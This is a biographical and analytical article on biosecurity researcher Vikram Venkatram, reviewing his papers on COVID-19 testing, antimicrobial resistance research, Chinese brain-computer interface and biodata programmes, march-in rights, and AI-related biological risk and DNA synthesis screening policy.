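# Vikram Venkatram: career and publications in biotechnology and AI policy

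## Education and early biosecurity work, 2020–2022

Vikram Venkatram is a research analyst working on biotechnology at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. CSET studies the security implications of new technologies and writes mainly for policymakers. Venkatram's CSET page lists research reports, explainers, op-eds and formal comments to US government agencies, most of them written with colleagues.

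Two terms, "biosecurity" and "dual-use", recur in his work from the start. Biosecurity means measures to prevent, detect and respond to harmful biological events, especially the deliberate misuse of biology. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* works through two such events, one in which a malicious actor makes and releases a pathogen or toxin, and one in which a laboratory doing legitimate research has an accident. (Specialists often call protection against accidents "biosafety", though the two overlap in practice.) Dual-use research or technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. A standard example, which DiEuliis and Giordano (2022) also use in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, is the horsepox virus, which was extinct until researchers working on a vaccine reported in 2018 that they had built it from scratch.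 This raised the worry that others might use the same methods to build a more dangerous relative.

### Studies at Georgetown

Venkatram has a Bachelor of Science in Foreign Service in Science, Technology, and International Affairs, with a minor in biology, and an M.A. in Security Studies, both from Georgetown. According to his biography in *The COVID Crisis* (Venkatram and Giordano, 2020), a paper for a Pentagon programme, he concentrated on Science, Technology, and Security within his major and was by then doing graduate work through an accelerated programme joining the two degrees.

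None of his biographies gives a graduation year, but in the summer of 2021 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs, described him as a recent graduate of the School of Foreign Service and a second-year student in the Security Studies Program. So by then he had finished his first degree and was still working on his second.

In 2020 he was also a scholar of Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute-Pellegrino Center Program in Brain Science and Global Health Law and Policy, which the university's Law Center and Medical Center sponsor jointly. His biography gives a shorter name without the word "Brain", which obscures the programme's purpose. The O'Neill Institute (2014) described its aim as finding ways for neuroscience to reduce the worldwide burden of non-communicable diseases, and developing the accompanying law and policy. That aim was not closely related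 to pandemics, and the programme's connection to biosecurity was through James Giordano, a co-director who became Venkatram's co-author.

Giordano was then a professor of neurology and biochemistry at Georgetown University Medical Center and chief of its Neuroethics Studies Program. He was also a scientific advisory fellow to the Pentagon programme that issued the paper and a senior fellow in biosecurity and ethics at the US Naval War College, and had previously been a fellow for biowarfare and biosecurity at US Special Operations Command. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *James Giordano* now lists him as head of a centre on deterrence and weapons of mass destruction at National Defense University and professor emeritus at Georgetown. A note to Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads*, also lists him as special adviser to the assistant secretary of war responsible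 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters.

### *The COVID Crisis*, April 2020

The paper is dated 22 April 2020, six weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. It was published by the Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a programme of the Pentagon's Joint Staff that circulates papers and hosts talks by outside specialists. It includes a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Department of Defense. Venkatram is listed first, and Giordano is described in the biographies as the senior author. The paper is a four-page commentary with no new data, and about half of its 24 footnotes cite news reports and magazine articles.

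Venkatram and Giordano began with the severe shortage of test kits in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had tried to develop its own test instead of following the WHO's recommendations. Without enough tests, nobody could tell how many people in each state had caught the virus, which hampered the public health response and left the government with little information for deciding how to steady the economy.

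The authors thought that more kits of the same sort would have solved only part of the problem. The standard test used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. A PCR test therefore detects the virus itself. The authors listed three weaknesses: results were slow to reach doctors and patients, a test taken too soon after infection could miss the virus, and the test could not distinguish people who had recovered from those who had never been infected.

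An antibody test, also called a serological test, checks the blood for the antibodies that the immune system makes against a particular virus. These remain after the virus has gone, and people who never felt ill make them too. Venkatram and Giordano argued that with enough antibody tests, officials could measure how far the virus had really spread, estimate how many people remained vulnerable, make better forecasts, and identify people who were already immune and could go back to work. The tests would also show who could donate "convalescent plasma", blood plasma from recovered patients, which doctors were trying as a treatment. Venkatram and Giordano wrote that nobody yet knew how well the treatment worked and that suitable plasma would be scarce in the near term. They still thought it promising, both as a treatment in its own right and as a stopgap until antiviral drugs or a vaccine arrived.

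The paper makes a good case for measuring the epidemic this way. Its case for sending people back to work on the strength of a test is weaker, and it lists the faults of PCR but none for antibody tests. False positives matter a great deal when few people have had the disease. Suppose that 5% of a population has been infected and that the test is right 95% of the time, for infected and uninfected people alike. Among 10,000 people, 475 of the 500 who have had the virus test positive, and so do 475 of the 9,500 who have not. Half of the people told that they have antibodies have none. A statistician who knows the error rate can correct a survey for this, but a nurse deciding whether it is safe to go back on the ward cannot tell whether their own positive result is false.

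After discussing testing, the authors argued more broadly that the country had been warned but had not prepared. Coronaviruses were well known, they wrote, and others had already identified the danger of a viral pandemic and passed the warning on. They wrote that "awareness is only one component of preparedness" and that the country lacked the means to act on the warning, such as treatments, ventilators and trained people who could be put to work quickly.

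This is the most useful idea in the paper, but it gets rather little support. Venkatram and Giordano relied on a single *Time* article, cited twice, as evidence that the warnings existed. The article was about an intelligence report on pandemic readiness that the Trump administration was holding back. As a remedy, they called for a "whole-of-nation" approach that went beyond coordination among government agencies, and for cooperation with other countries on disease surveillance and prompt notification of outbreaks. They did not say which agency should do what, how much it would cost, or what should come first.

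Because their readers were military, Venkatram and Giordano also had to explain why a natural outbreak was a military concern. They argued that COVID-19 had shown adversaries where the United States was weak, and that an adversary could deliberately exploit the same weaknesses. In one sentence, they added that gene editing, drones and the diversion of biological data would multiply the risk. They wrote that "we" had said this before, but the four earlier works in the footnotes are by Giordano and other colleagues, not Venkatram. Still, the sentence is an early sign of Venkatram's interest in how biological risk changes as the tools of biology improve and become easier to obtain, a concern he returned to at CSET.

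### The paper against later knowledge

Venkatram and Giordano made three claims about the origin of the virus, which have held up to different degrees. They wrote that no evidence pointed to a biological weapon, that the virus occurred naturally and had spread from animals to people, and that it had passed from horseshoe bats to humans by way of pangolins (scaly, ant-eating mammals).

The first claim has held up. In a February 2022 article, Diane DiEuliis of National Defense University and Giordano still found "ample evidence" that the virus did not come out of bioweapons work. They no longer treated the second claim as settled. They wrote that there were indications in support of both a natural jump from animals and an accidental infection in a laboratory in Wuhan. The best available analyses, including those of the US intelligence agencies, were inconclusive. The 2022 article does not mention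 pangolins. That claim had little support even in 2020, since the footnote in that passage covers only the bats.

Giordano's public position had begun to soften within weeks. In *Biosecurity Is the Lesson We Need to Learn from the Coronavirus Pandemic*, published on 11 May 2020, Gerstein and Giordano (2020) repeated that there was no scientific evidence of bioengineering, but they listed laboratory experiments with pathogens, wet markets and habitat destruction among the human activities that open "windows of vulnerability". A month later he gave a talk for the SMA. He had earlier treated an intermediate animal as a fact, but according to the summary by NSI (2020), which publishes the programme's papers and talks, he now left open whether the virus had passed from bats to people directly or indirectly.

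Plenty of people wrote with the same confidence in April 2020, so it would be unfair to make too much of the original error. The argument about readiness does not depend on where the virus came from, since a shortage of tests is a problem either way. But the origin does affect what to recommend. A wildlife origin would point mostly to surveillance and public health, while a laboratory accident would make oversight of research central, a subject the 2020 paper does not address. DiEuliis and Giordano took it up in 2022, treating a laboratory leak as a "what if" exercise that was useful even if no leak had happened. They asked for closer vetting of foreign laboratories that receive US money for gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily), routine international reporting of laboratory-acquired infections, and standard forensic tools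 that could tell an engineered microbe from a natural one. Venkatram did not co-write that article, so the change of view it documents is Giordano's.

In the 2020 paper, Venkatram and Giordano were more cautious about immunity in one place than in another. When they introduced antibody tests, they cited a Food and Drug Administration statement and wrote that people with antibodies would "likely" be immune, "at least in the short-term". Two sentences later, they dropped the qualification and wrote that the tests identify "those individuals who are immune" and can staff the economy. For the more general claim that antibodies keep working after recovery, they cited a chapter on laboratory methods in a microbiology textbook from 2009, a decade before the virus appeared.

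The cautious version was right, because reinfection turned out to be common, especially after the Omicron variant spread at the end of 2021, although an earlier infection still gave people considerable protection against severe illness. Reinfection does little to weaken the argument for antibody surveys, which record past infections whether or not people can catch the virus again. It is a bigger problem for the idea of an immune workforce, because certificates of immunity would have needed an expiry date, and nobody in April 2020 knew how long immunity would last.

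### Internships and other early writing

Venkatram spent the summer of 2021 at the Atlantic Council, in Forward Defense, the part of its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security that works on US military power. Two pieces from that summer are still available. Both describe public events with generals, and the opinions in them are the speakers'.

*The United States and NATO modernize to meet a changing European security landscape* (Venkatram, 2021) reports a 9 June conversation with General Tod Wolters, who commanded US forces in Europe and NATO's forces there. Most of it concerned deterrence, hybrid attacks and where the United States should station its troops. Biology came up once, when the moderator asked about COVID-19. Wolters answered that the pandemic had pushed the allies to work together more openly on protective equipment, testing and vaccination, and that NATO had maintained its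 pre-pandemic ability to deter. The second piece, the Atlantic Council's *Air Force Chief of Staff discusses air warfare in an era of strategic competition*, covers a 1 July event with General Charles Q. Brown Jr. Brown discussed how fast the Air Force must change, hypersonic missiles, nuclear modernization and recruitment, and briefly mentioned that pilot training had kept up through the pandemic. Neither piece is about biosecurity or reveals much about Venkatram's own views.

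He also interned at the US Department of State. Only the CSET biography mentions this, and it gives neither a date nor an office.

The only record of Venkatram's work for the Mad Scientist network is in his biographies, which say that the network featured it but give no title. Mad Scientist is an initiative of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command that gathers outside ideas about future warfare. According to GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?*, the Army relaunched it in 2015 with conferences, a network and later a blog, and for some years it held an annual conference with Georgetown. Venkatram's April 2020 biography already mentions his work for the network, so the work must date from his student years.

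The description of his interests in those biographies also changed. In 2020 they were listed as biosecurity and biohazard response, dual-use neuroscience and technology, and "global surveillance and policy", which might mean disease monitoring or something wider. Giordano specialised in dual-use neuroscience, which Giordano and DiEuliis (2021), in *Emerging Neuroscience and Technology (NeuroS/T)*, describe as a source of tools that armies and intelligence services might use to influence how their rivals think, feel and behave. By the summer of 2021, Venkatram's biography no longer mentioned neuroscience. It listed his main interests as biosecurity issues in a broad sense, from pandemic preparedness and emerging biotechnology to environmental security and bioethics.

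The CSET biography narrows his stated interests to "emerging issues in biotechnology". It repeats the 2020 list almost word for word, but as a description of his prior work. His CSET page also lists a 2024 study of Chinese research on brain-computer interfaces, so he did not leave neuroscience entirely. None of the three biographies includes artificial intelligence among his interests, although much of his work published since then is about it.

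## Joining CSET and its studies of biomedical research and data

Venkatram probably joined CSET by about January 2023, some eighteen months after the summer in which he was a second-year master's student. His CSET profile gives no joining date, but the earliest item on CSET's list of his work is a joint comment to the White House on biotechnology. The comment is undated but cites work from October 2022. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submitted its answer to the same call for comments, *Response to RFI; National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative* (2023), on 20 January 2023. In July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* page still listed Venkatram as a research analyst.

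Biotechnology was a fairly new subject at CSET, which had worked mainly on artificial intelligence and advanced computing. It planned to start a series of biotechnology projects in 2021 using the same tools, chiefly large collections of publication records and translated documents. Anna Puglisi, previously the US government's National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia, was the director of its biotechnology programmes in January 2022. The broadcaster KION reported that she had told a Senate hearing in 2021 that China had "the largest genomic holdings of anywhere in the world". Venkatram later co-wrote a report on that subject. Puglisi was no longer listed on the team page by July 2026.

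Venkatram's most frequent co-authors on biology have been Steph Batalis and Caroline Schuerger, who both hold doctorates. The three also wrote together about language models in the life sciences. Batalis is a research fellow focused on biotechnology. Schuerger, also a research fellow, had left CSET by May 2024. Before she worked with Venkatram, she co-wrote a study with Puglisi that used publications to locate high-containment laboratories. Katherine Quinn, a data scientist, co-wrote two of the reports below with Venkatram.

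### The biomanufacturing comment

In September 2022, President Biden signed an executive order creating a National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then issued a request for information, which agencies use to gather public comments before writing guidance or policy. Schuerger, Batalis and Venkatram responded in CSET's *Comment to the National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative*.

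They were most worried about supply in an emergency. They wrote that the United States depended on foreign suppliers for nearly half of its approved vaccines and had little spare capacity of its own. They recommended moving vaccine production to the United States, investing in factories that could switch products, and approving changes to existing production lines more quickly. They also proposed worker training programmes open to high school graduates and people who had lost other manufacturing jobs. They asked the government to support young companies through tax credits and purchasing, and to fund research on a wide range of potential pandemic pathogens, because research had tended to follow outbreaks.

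The authors also recommended designating biomanufacturing as critical infrastructure and protecting it against cyberattacks, intruders and insiders. They wanted biological data to be in standard formats, accessible to US researchers and hard to steal. They proposed a new economic indicator of the country's capacity to make vaccines and medicines, based on the location and output of each plant. They argued that federal biosafety rules covered only a fraction of work on dangerous pathogens and should cover all high-containment research.

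Most of the proposals are sensible, and the plant-by-plant indicator is a good idea because a government needs to measure capacity before it can fix a shortage. But the White House had asked what level of investment would be meaningful, and the authors did not give an amount or rank their proposals. The figure on foreign vaccines was based on a CSET analysis that was still unpublished.

### Counting papers on antimicrobial resistance

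Venkatram's first full research report at CSET, *The Antimicrobial Resistance Research Landscape and Emerging Solutions* (Venkatram and Quinn, 2023), came out in November 2023. It covers who studies antimicrobial resistance (AMR), how much they publish, and on what topics. Microbes become resistant when a drug kills the vulnerable ones and leaves the hardier ones to multiply. Drug-resistant bacteria directly killed 1.27 million people in 2019, and few drugs can replace those that no longer work. Of the 12 antibiotics approved between 2017 and June 2022, 10 belonged to classes that some bacteria could already resist.

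The method was bibliometric analysis. Researchers collect the records of many papers, including their abstracts, authors, institutions, funders and citations, and count them to see who works on what. Nobody reads all the papers, so the results depend heavily on how the search selects them.

Venkatram and Quinn started with CSET's "merged corpus", a collection of more than 260 million publication records from several databases. A keyword search found about 1.4 million papers on microbes from 2000 to 2021. They then searched those papers for terms such as "antibiotic resistance" and "multi-resistant bacteria". Some terms matched irrelevant papers. "Drug resistance", for example, is also a problem in cancer treatment, so they kept papers with that phrase only if the papers also contained a term about infectious disease. They excluded papers that mentioned words such as "leukemia" or "herbicide".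 They revised the keywords three times, reading sample abstracts each time, and had an outside specialist check the list. This left 211,831 papers on antimicrobial resistance (AMR).

Colleagues then reviewed a random sample of 200 AMR papers and 100 papers on microbes in general, and found about 4% of them irrelevant. At that rate, about 8,500 of the AMR papers would be irrelevant, too few to overturn the main comparisons. The review could not show how many relevant papers the search had missed, because it sampled only papers the search had found. The authors acknowledged that they might have undercounted the world's research because all the search keywords were in English.

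The United States produced about 20% of the AMR papers and China about 19%, each more than three times as many as the United Kingdom in third place. By 2021 China was publishing more per year than the United States. Venkatram and Quinn suggested that China's rise might simply reflect growth in all its research on microbes. Only 12% of that research was about AMR, compared with 15% worldwide, 24% in Iran and 28% in Nigeria. No African country was among the top 20 publishers, although sub-Saharan Africa has the most AMR deaths per head.

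The authors recommended that US agencies fund more work on newer approaches, including phage therapy (treating infections with viruses that attack bacteria), synthetic antimicrobials and the microbiome. Papers on these approaches made up 7% of the total, rising to about 11% in 2021, and other scientists cited them more often than average. Counting papers cannot show whether the science in them is good or whether it led to a treatment. Perhaps agencies should fund more of this work, but the count cannot show whether the small share means that a promising field is short of money or that scientists have looked at it and found it difficult.

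The World Health Organization published a list of priority bacteria in 2017. Of the papers on antimicrobial resistance, 57% discussed at least one of the listed bacteria, but research on them did not jump after the list appeared. The data covered only four years after the announcement, and research takes longer than that to fund and publish. Venkatram and Quinn concluded that a government hoping to redirect research has to start well before it needs the results.

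They also recommended legislation and closer cooperation with badly affected countries, and discussed two bills. The PASTEUR Act would pay companies a subscription for access to new antimicrobials, so that their income would not depend on how many doses they sold. The STAAR Act would strengthen monitoring and revive a federal task force that had expired in 2006. The argument for PASTEUR is that these drugs cost a great deal to develop and earn little, which the publication data neither support nor contradict.

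### Chinese research on brain-computer interfaces

Venkatram had listed dual-use neuroscience among his interests as a student, and he returned to it in *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a March 2024 report with seven other authors. The first author, William Hannas, is CSET's lead analyst and was formerly the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China. Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou also work at CSET, while Rishika Chauhan and John O'Callaghan are at King's College London. Max Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist, and Jennifer Wang, a contractor for US government neurotechnology programmes, served as the subject experts. Only their two assessments are individually credited, so it is unclear which parts Venkatram wrote.

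A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects a brain directly to a machine through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. Doctors have used BCIs mainly to help people with paralysis and similar conditions. The authors wanted to know whether Chinese scientists were also working towards BCIs that would enhance the minds of healthy people, as some of those scientists had said they were.

The team could not identify enhancement research by keywords alone, since the same device might serve a patient or a healthy user, so it combined searches with human judgement. A search for "brain-computer interface" in English and Chinese found 1,562 papers with Chinese affiliations from 2020 to 2022. Wang and Riesenhuber independently judged which ones showed a current or potential use for enhancement, and agreed on 106. The team added 35 papers found by other means, then looked for more through co-authors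 and references, with the experts vetting each batch. The final set contained 663 papers and 114 patents.

Most of the work used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. EEG is cheap and safe, but the signal is poor, and many of the papers were attempts to extract more from it with machine learning. Both experts noticed the interest in reading people's mental states, and Riesenhuber was surprised by how many papers dealt with emotion. He called experiments in flying drones by thought "gimmicks" for now, because manual control works much better. The authors judged China's scalp-based research comparable to that of other advanced countries and thought its work on implants was catching up. About 84% of the papers had no foreign co-author. American scientists were the most common foreign co-authors, on 50 papers.

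The authors recommended that a consortium of governments and private organizations monitor the field through open sources. They also concluded that China had a realistic path to a "merger" of human and machine intelligence, a claim that goes well beyond the data. Because the experts chose papers for their relevance to enhancement, the collection cannot show how much of China's BCI research aims at enhancement. Official Chinese guidelines from February 2024 are better evidence of intent, since they name "augmentative" BCI research as a separate category.

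Tianjin University ranked first among institutions, with 95 papers, and its vice president, Ming Dong, was the most frequent author. These rankings also need some caution. The search spread through co-authors, which made large, well-connected groups easier to find than small ones, and the last round looked specifically for more papers by the 30 most prominent authors. The lists are more useful for identifying whom to watch, which was one of their purposes, than for measuring who leads the field.

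### Biological data as a national resource

Two months later, Schuerger, Venkatram and Quinn (2024) published the report *China and Medical AI*, which examined how China collects biological data, or "biodata", and what this might mean for economic competition with the United States. Biodata includes DNA sequences, medical images and health records. Developers of medical AI need large amounts of it, for instance to predict how a patient will respond to a drug or to find signs of disease in a scan.

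This time the authors mainly read Chinese laws and plans, with a little counting of papers and short accounts of companies such as Infervision, whose software for reading lung scans is approved in China, Europe and the United States. They found policies that required hospitals to digitize records, gathered data in national centres and restricted its export. Meanwhile, Chinese researchers could use public databases in the United States and elsewhere. Some of the collection inside China was coercive. The authors cited reports by Human Rights Watch and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that officials had taken DNA and other biometric data from millions of people without informed consent.

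They found that the United States published only slightly more medical AI papers than China in 2021. They warned that the number of papers "does not account for the quality or impact", that company claims could not be taken at face value, and that nobody could yet tell how well the Chinese plans were working. They made no detailed recommendations but asked policymakers to consider China's advantage in data when planning support for the US bioeconomy.

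The argument depends on an imbalance of access, which the CSET report overstates when it says that the rest of the world could not use China's data. Its appendix describes a 2019 regulation under which a foreign organization could apply through a Chinese sponsor. Still, the imbalance was real, and the argument spread. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a chapter by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, makes the same argument in such similar language that the CSET report was probably a source.

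Venkatram spoke about this change in attitude to Bloomberg in April 2026, for an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *China races to build record biobank to rival US drugs research*. (A biobank stores biological samples and data about them.) He said the idea of biodata as "sort of a strategic resource" had been growing in the United States, especially as Americans became more aware of competition with China over biotechnology. In the published remark, he neither defended nor criticized the restrictions that followed from this idea.

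In 2025 the US government changed the situation that he and his co-authors had described in 2024 by blocking researchers in China and five other countries from 21 datasets held by the National Institutes of Health. China's own data stores were large but less orderly than its plans suggested, with institutions using different standards for collecting and keeping data. A scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Bloomberg did not name, estimated that about 80% of Chinese bioscience still relied on US-based databases and that China would need five to ten years to manage with its own. If that is roughly right, China's advantage in 2024 depended a good deal on open access to American data, and the US government could remove part of that advantage by restricting access.

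### March-in rights

In April 2025, Venkatram and Jack Corrigan, now a non-resident fellow at CSET, wrote an article in *The National Interest* about inventions that taxpayers have helped to fund. CSET summarizes the article in *Trump Should Not Abandon March-In Rights*.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, companies and other recipients of federal research money own the patents on what they invent, and license them to firms that can develop a product. In return, the government keeps some rights, including the right to "march in" and require the patent holder to license the invention to someone else, such as a maker of generic drugs. The grounds for marching in include a failure to bring the invention to practical use and an unmet health or safety need. Agencies have refused every request to march in, according to UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines.

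The dispute is about whether a high price can justify using march-in rights. The first Trump administration proposed a rule against using them because of price alone. The Biden administration dropped that proposal and in December 2023 issued draft guidance that made price a possible factor for the first time, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Biden Admin Proposes Framework for Exercising March-In Rights*. Corrigan and Venkatram wanted the new Trump administration to keep the option. They wrote that ruling out price would give companies "near-total control over the terms" on which Americans benefit from inventions their taxes helped create. The FTC (2024), the US competition regulator, had already supported the draft as a way to keep taxpayer-funded medicines affordable.

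Opponents have a legal objection and an economic one. C-IP2's *Comment by 22 Scholars and Former Officials on Bayh Dole Guidance Framework* (2024) points out that the Bayh-Dole Act's section on march-in rights never mentions price, and that Congress has written price controls explicitly when it wanted them. Supporters of the guidance reply that the act's definition of practical application includes making an invention available to the public "on reasonable terms", and that a price few people can pay is not reasonable. Both readings are possible, though the act's sponsors, Birch Bayh and Bob Dole, wrote in 2002 that they had not meant for the government to set prices.

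The economic objection to march-in is that it would deter investment. A university patent is usually a long way from a product, and a company that licenses one may spend years and a great deal of money on development. Companies will be less willing to do so if an agency can later give the same rights to a competitor because the price seems too high. The draft also covered every federally funded invention, so the uncertainty would reach well beyond medicines. CSIS's *The Use of March-In Rights Could Undermine Innovation and National Security* extends the objection to national security.

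The likely benefit is also smaller than Corrigan and Venkatram's language suggests. John Manchester of the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the policy, cited studies in a Government Accountability Office review that put the share of medicines affected as low as 2% over more than forty years. That figure weakens the case for march-in as a general remedy for drug prices, but it also makes it harder to argue that the policy would do great damage to the drug industry. A narrower version of Corrigan and Venkatram's argument still holds, namely that an agency should be able to consider price in the rare case where public money paid for the essential patents and patients cannot afford the drug.

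The guidance was still a draft in March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the GAO had found a "lack of interagency consensus" on it and doubted that the guidance would do much to lower drug prices. According to UAEM (2025), the Trump administration also used the Bayh-Dole Act in August 2025 to begin a review of Harvard University's patents from federally funded research, with a view to taking over the patents or licensing them to others.

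## Writing on AI and biological risk, 2023–2026

Venkatram's first piece on AI at CSET was mostly about its benefits. *Large Language Models in Biology*, a short 2023 article he wrote with Batalis and Schuerger, responded to news stories about the dangers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. LLMs learn patterns from huge amounts of text, and researchers can train similar models on chemical structures or DNA, which can also be written as strings of letters. The three accepted that such systems might someday help untrained people make biological or chemical weapons, but they wanted the discussion to give due weight to what scientists could do with the technology.

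In drug discovery, a model that reads chemical structures as text can suggest molecules that might act on a disease-causing protein. The authors wrote that these models had already outperformed traditional methods in some cases, and that researchers had also used LLMs to design or improve antibodies. In genetics, models trained on DNA may pick out patterns too subtle for people to notice. The authors cited a prize-winning model that tracked mutations in the COVID-19 virus and predicted possible variants of concern. In precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, an LLM could look for trends in health records, but companies were still checking whether their chatbots for doctors were safe and accurate. The authors thought further progress would need more researchers trained in both biology and computer science, more representative health data, and cheaper computing for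 universities.

As in the COVID-19 example, health officials want to know which mutations could make a virus worse, but someone planning to misuse a virus might want the same information. The 2023 article does not address this problem, but nearly everything Venkatram wrote on the subject afterwards does.

### The Biden order and what became of it

CSET explained the biological risk section of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in a blog post that it lists among Venkatram's publications. The order required the Department of Homeland Security to tell the president which kinds of AI model most increased the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense had to commission the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study how models trained on biological data might raise or reduce biological risk. Developers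 also had to report their largest models to the government, and the computing threshold for reporting was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The order's most concrete biological provision dealt with synthetic DNA. Researchers routinely order custom strands by mail from companies that make them. Some strands code for toxins, and scientists can rebuild some viruses from their genetic sequence alone, as the horsepox work showed. The health department had published screening guidance for these companies in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but nobody had to follow it. Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a screening framework, and required recipients of federal research funding to buy from companies that followed it.

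The CSET post welcomed this but identified its main weakness. The rule would cover most biological research in the United States, but not a lone attacker without a federal grant. If the government feared that scenario, the post said, Congress would have to make screening universal. The post also asked which sequences the framework would cover, how officials would keep it up to date, and whether it would apply to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory.

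In June 2024 Venkatram moderated a panel on the order's first 180 days with Batalis, science policy consultant Sarah Carter, and Matthew Walsh of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. CSET's *Assessing the AIxBio Policy Landscape* is the record of the event, and a CSET post summarized it the following month. By then Homeland Security had delivered its report, the National Academies committee had begun to meet, and the White House had published the screening framework. NIST, the federal standards agency, was working on technical standards with outside experts. The panellists wanted future studies to compare what people could do with and without AI, and to account for AI's benefits as well as its risks.

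President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty for developers. The National Academies still published its study in March. The screening framework was a separate document and initially remained in place. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, federally funded researchers were expected to have to check their suppliers from 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to a notice on *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page run by the health department's preparedness office, ASPR. The replacement took another eighteen months.

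### Different tests for different models

In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, asked for advice on AI models for chemistry and biology. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) defined these broadly, as models that can help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. In *RFI Response*, Batalis and Venkatram (2024) answered that this definition covered several kinds of system that have little in common from a safety point of view, because their users, purposes and outputs differ. A chatbot gives text to a layperson, a biological design tool gives a predicted molecule to a specialist, and an autonomous platform acts in the physical world by running laboratory equipment.

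They therefore wanted evaluators to fit each test to the type of model and the specific risk. They also separated two questions that are easy to run together: whether a model can do something, and whether that ability would be any use to a malicious person. Their suggestions come to this:

| Type of model | Main worry | Testing the model | Testing its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A non-expert gets full instructions for a weapon | Are its answers on biology correct and complete? | Do people do better with it than with the internet and other sources? |
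| Biological design tool | A malicious actor designs a new or more dangerous pathogen or toxin | Are its predictions accurate and feasible? | What expertise does a user need, and how does the tool affect their decisions? |
| Autonomous experimental platform | The system plans and carries out the making of a harmful substance | Is its code correct, and how many steps of an experiment can it complete? | Can users get past its safeguards, and does it speed up their work? |

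Their best argument is that a test made up only of harmful tasks cannot distinguish a safe model from an incompetent one. For example, the physics of protein stability is the same for a common research protein, a medicine and a toxin, so a model that can stabilize the first two can stabilize the third. If a model does badly on toxins, it may just be bad at stabilizing proteins. Asking whether a model is "dual-use" doesn't help either, because they all are.

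The argument works very well for general properties like stability, but less well for abilities closer to the harm itself, such as predicting how easily a virus will spread between people. Evaluators could assess only the few abilities that might lead to a large outbreak. Batalis and Venkatram thought it might similarly be possible to identify a small high-risk subset of data, such as specific genetic elements from regulated pathogens. They expected any line drawn beyond that to be subjective and warned that removing data would make models worse at legitimate work. For example, a model trained without data on a dangerous class of molecules might fail to avoid them.

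They preferred that the government improve biological data, drawing on Venkatram's earlier work on China's data strategy. Protein structures are already stored in one well-maintained database, but measurements of gene activity are scattered across many small ones in different formats. They asked NIST to set standards for collecting and storing such data. They did not say how large a risk would justify withholding a model, which a regulator would eventually have to decide.

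### Buying dangerous DNA

Many biosecurity specialists focus on DNA suppliers because someone still has to make the physical material, whatever an AI model suggests. In CSET's *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA*, an April 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Batalis and Venkatram discussed the difficulties of screening DNA orders. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, later issued an audio version in a series based on its course readings.

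IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* distinguishes between screening the order and screening the customer. A company screens an order by comparing the sequence with known sequences of concern, and screens a customer by checking whether they are who they claim to be and have a legitimate use for the material.

Neither check is enough alone. A laboratory developing a vaccine may need part of a dangerous virus, so a match with a sequence of concern often means only that the customer works on that disease. In deciding whether to ship, the company has to weigh the risk of supplying an attacker against possibly delaying useful research and losing a customer. At the 2024 panel, Carter said that "there's very few resources about how those decisions should be made", although decisions on many flagged orders depend on a judgement about the customer. Batalis and Walsh saw a similar difficulty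 with the sequences, since the risk of a stretch of DNA depends on what someone does with it.

Most of the burden of screening falls on legitimate scientists, because nearly all customers are legitimate. They have to prove who they are, explain their work and sometimes wait. Screening also costs suppliers money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wrote that many US companies screened voluntarily, but that some US companies and many foreign ones did not, to save money. Companies that screened therefore risked losing business to those that didn't. Supporters of screening take the burden on scientists seriously. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization that wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, with access still cheap and easy for legitimate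 buyers.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy to replace the 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone receiving federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a system that NIST has verified. They must also verify each buyer's identity, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October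 2027.

Officials have answered most of the questions in the 2023 CSET post. NIST will maintain the list of sequences and test the screening systems, the government will review the policy at least every four years, and new benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorized. But the rule still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, which was the post's main concern. A supplier that sells only to them has no duty to screen.

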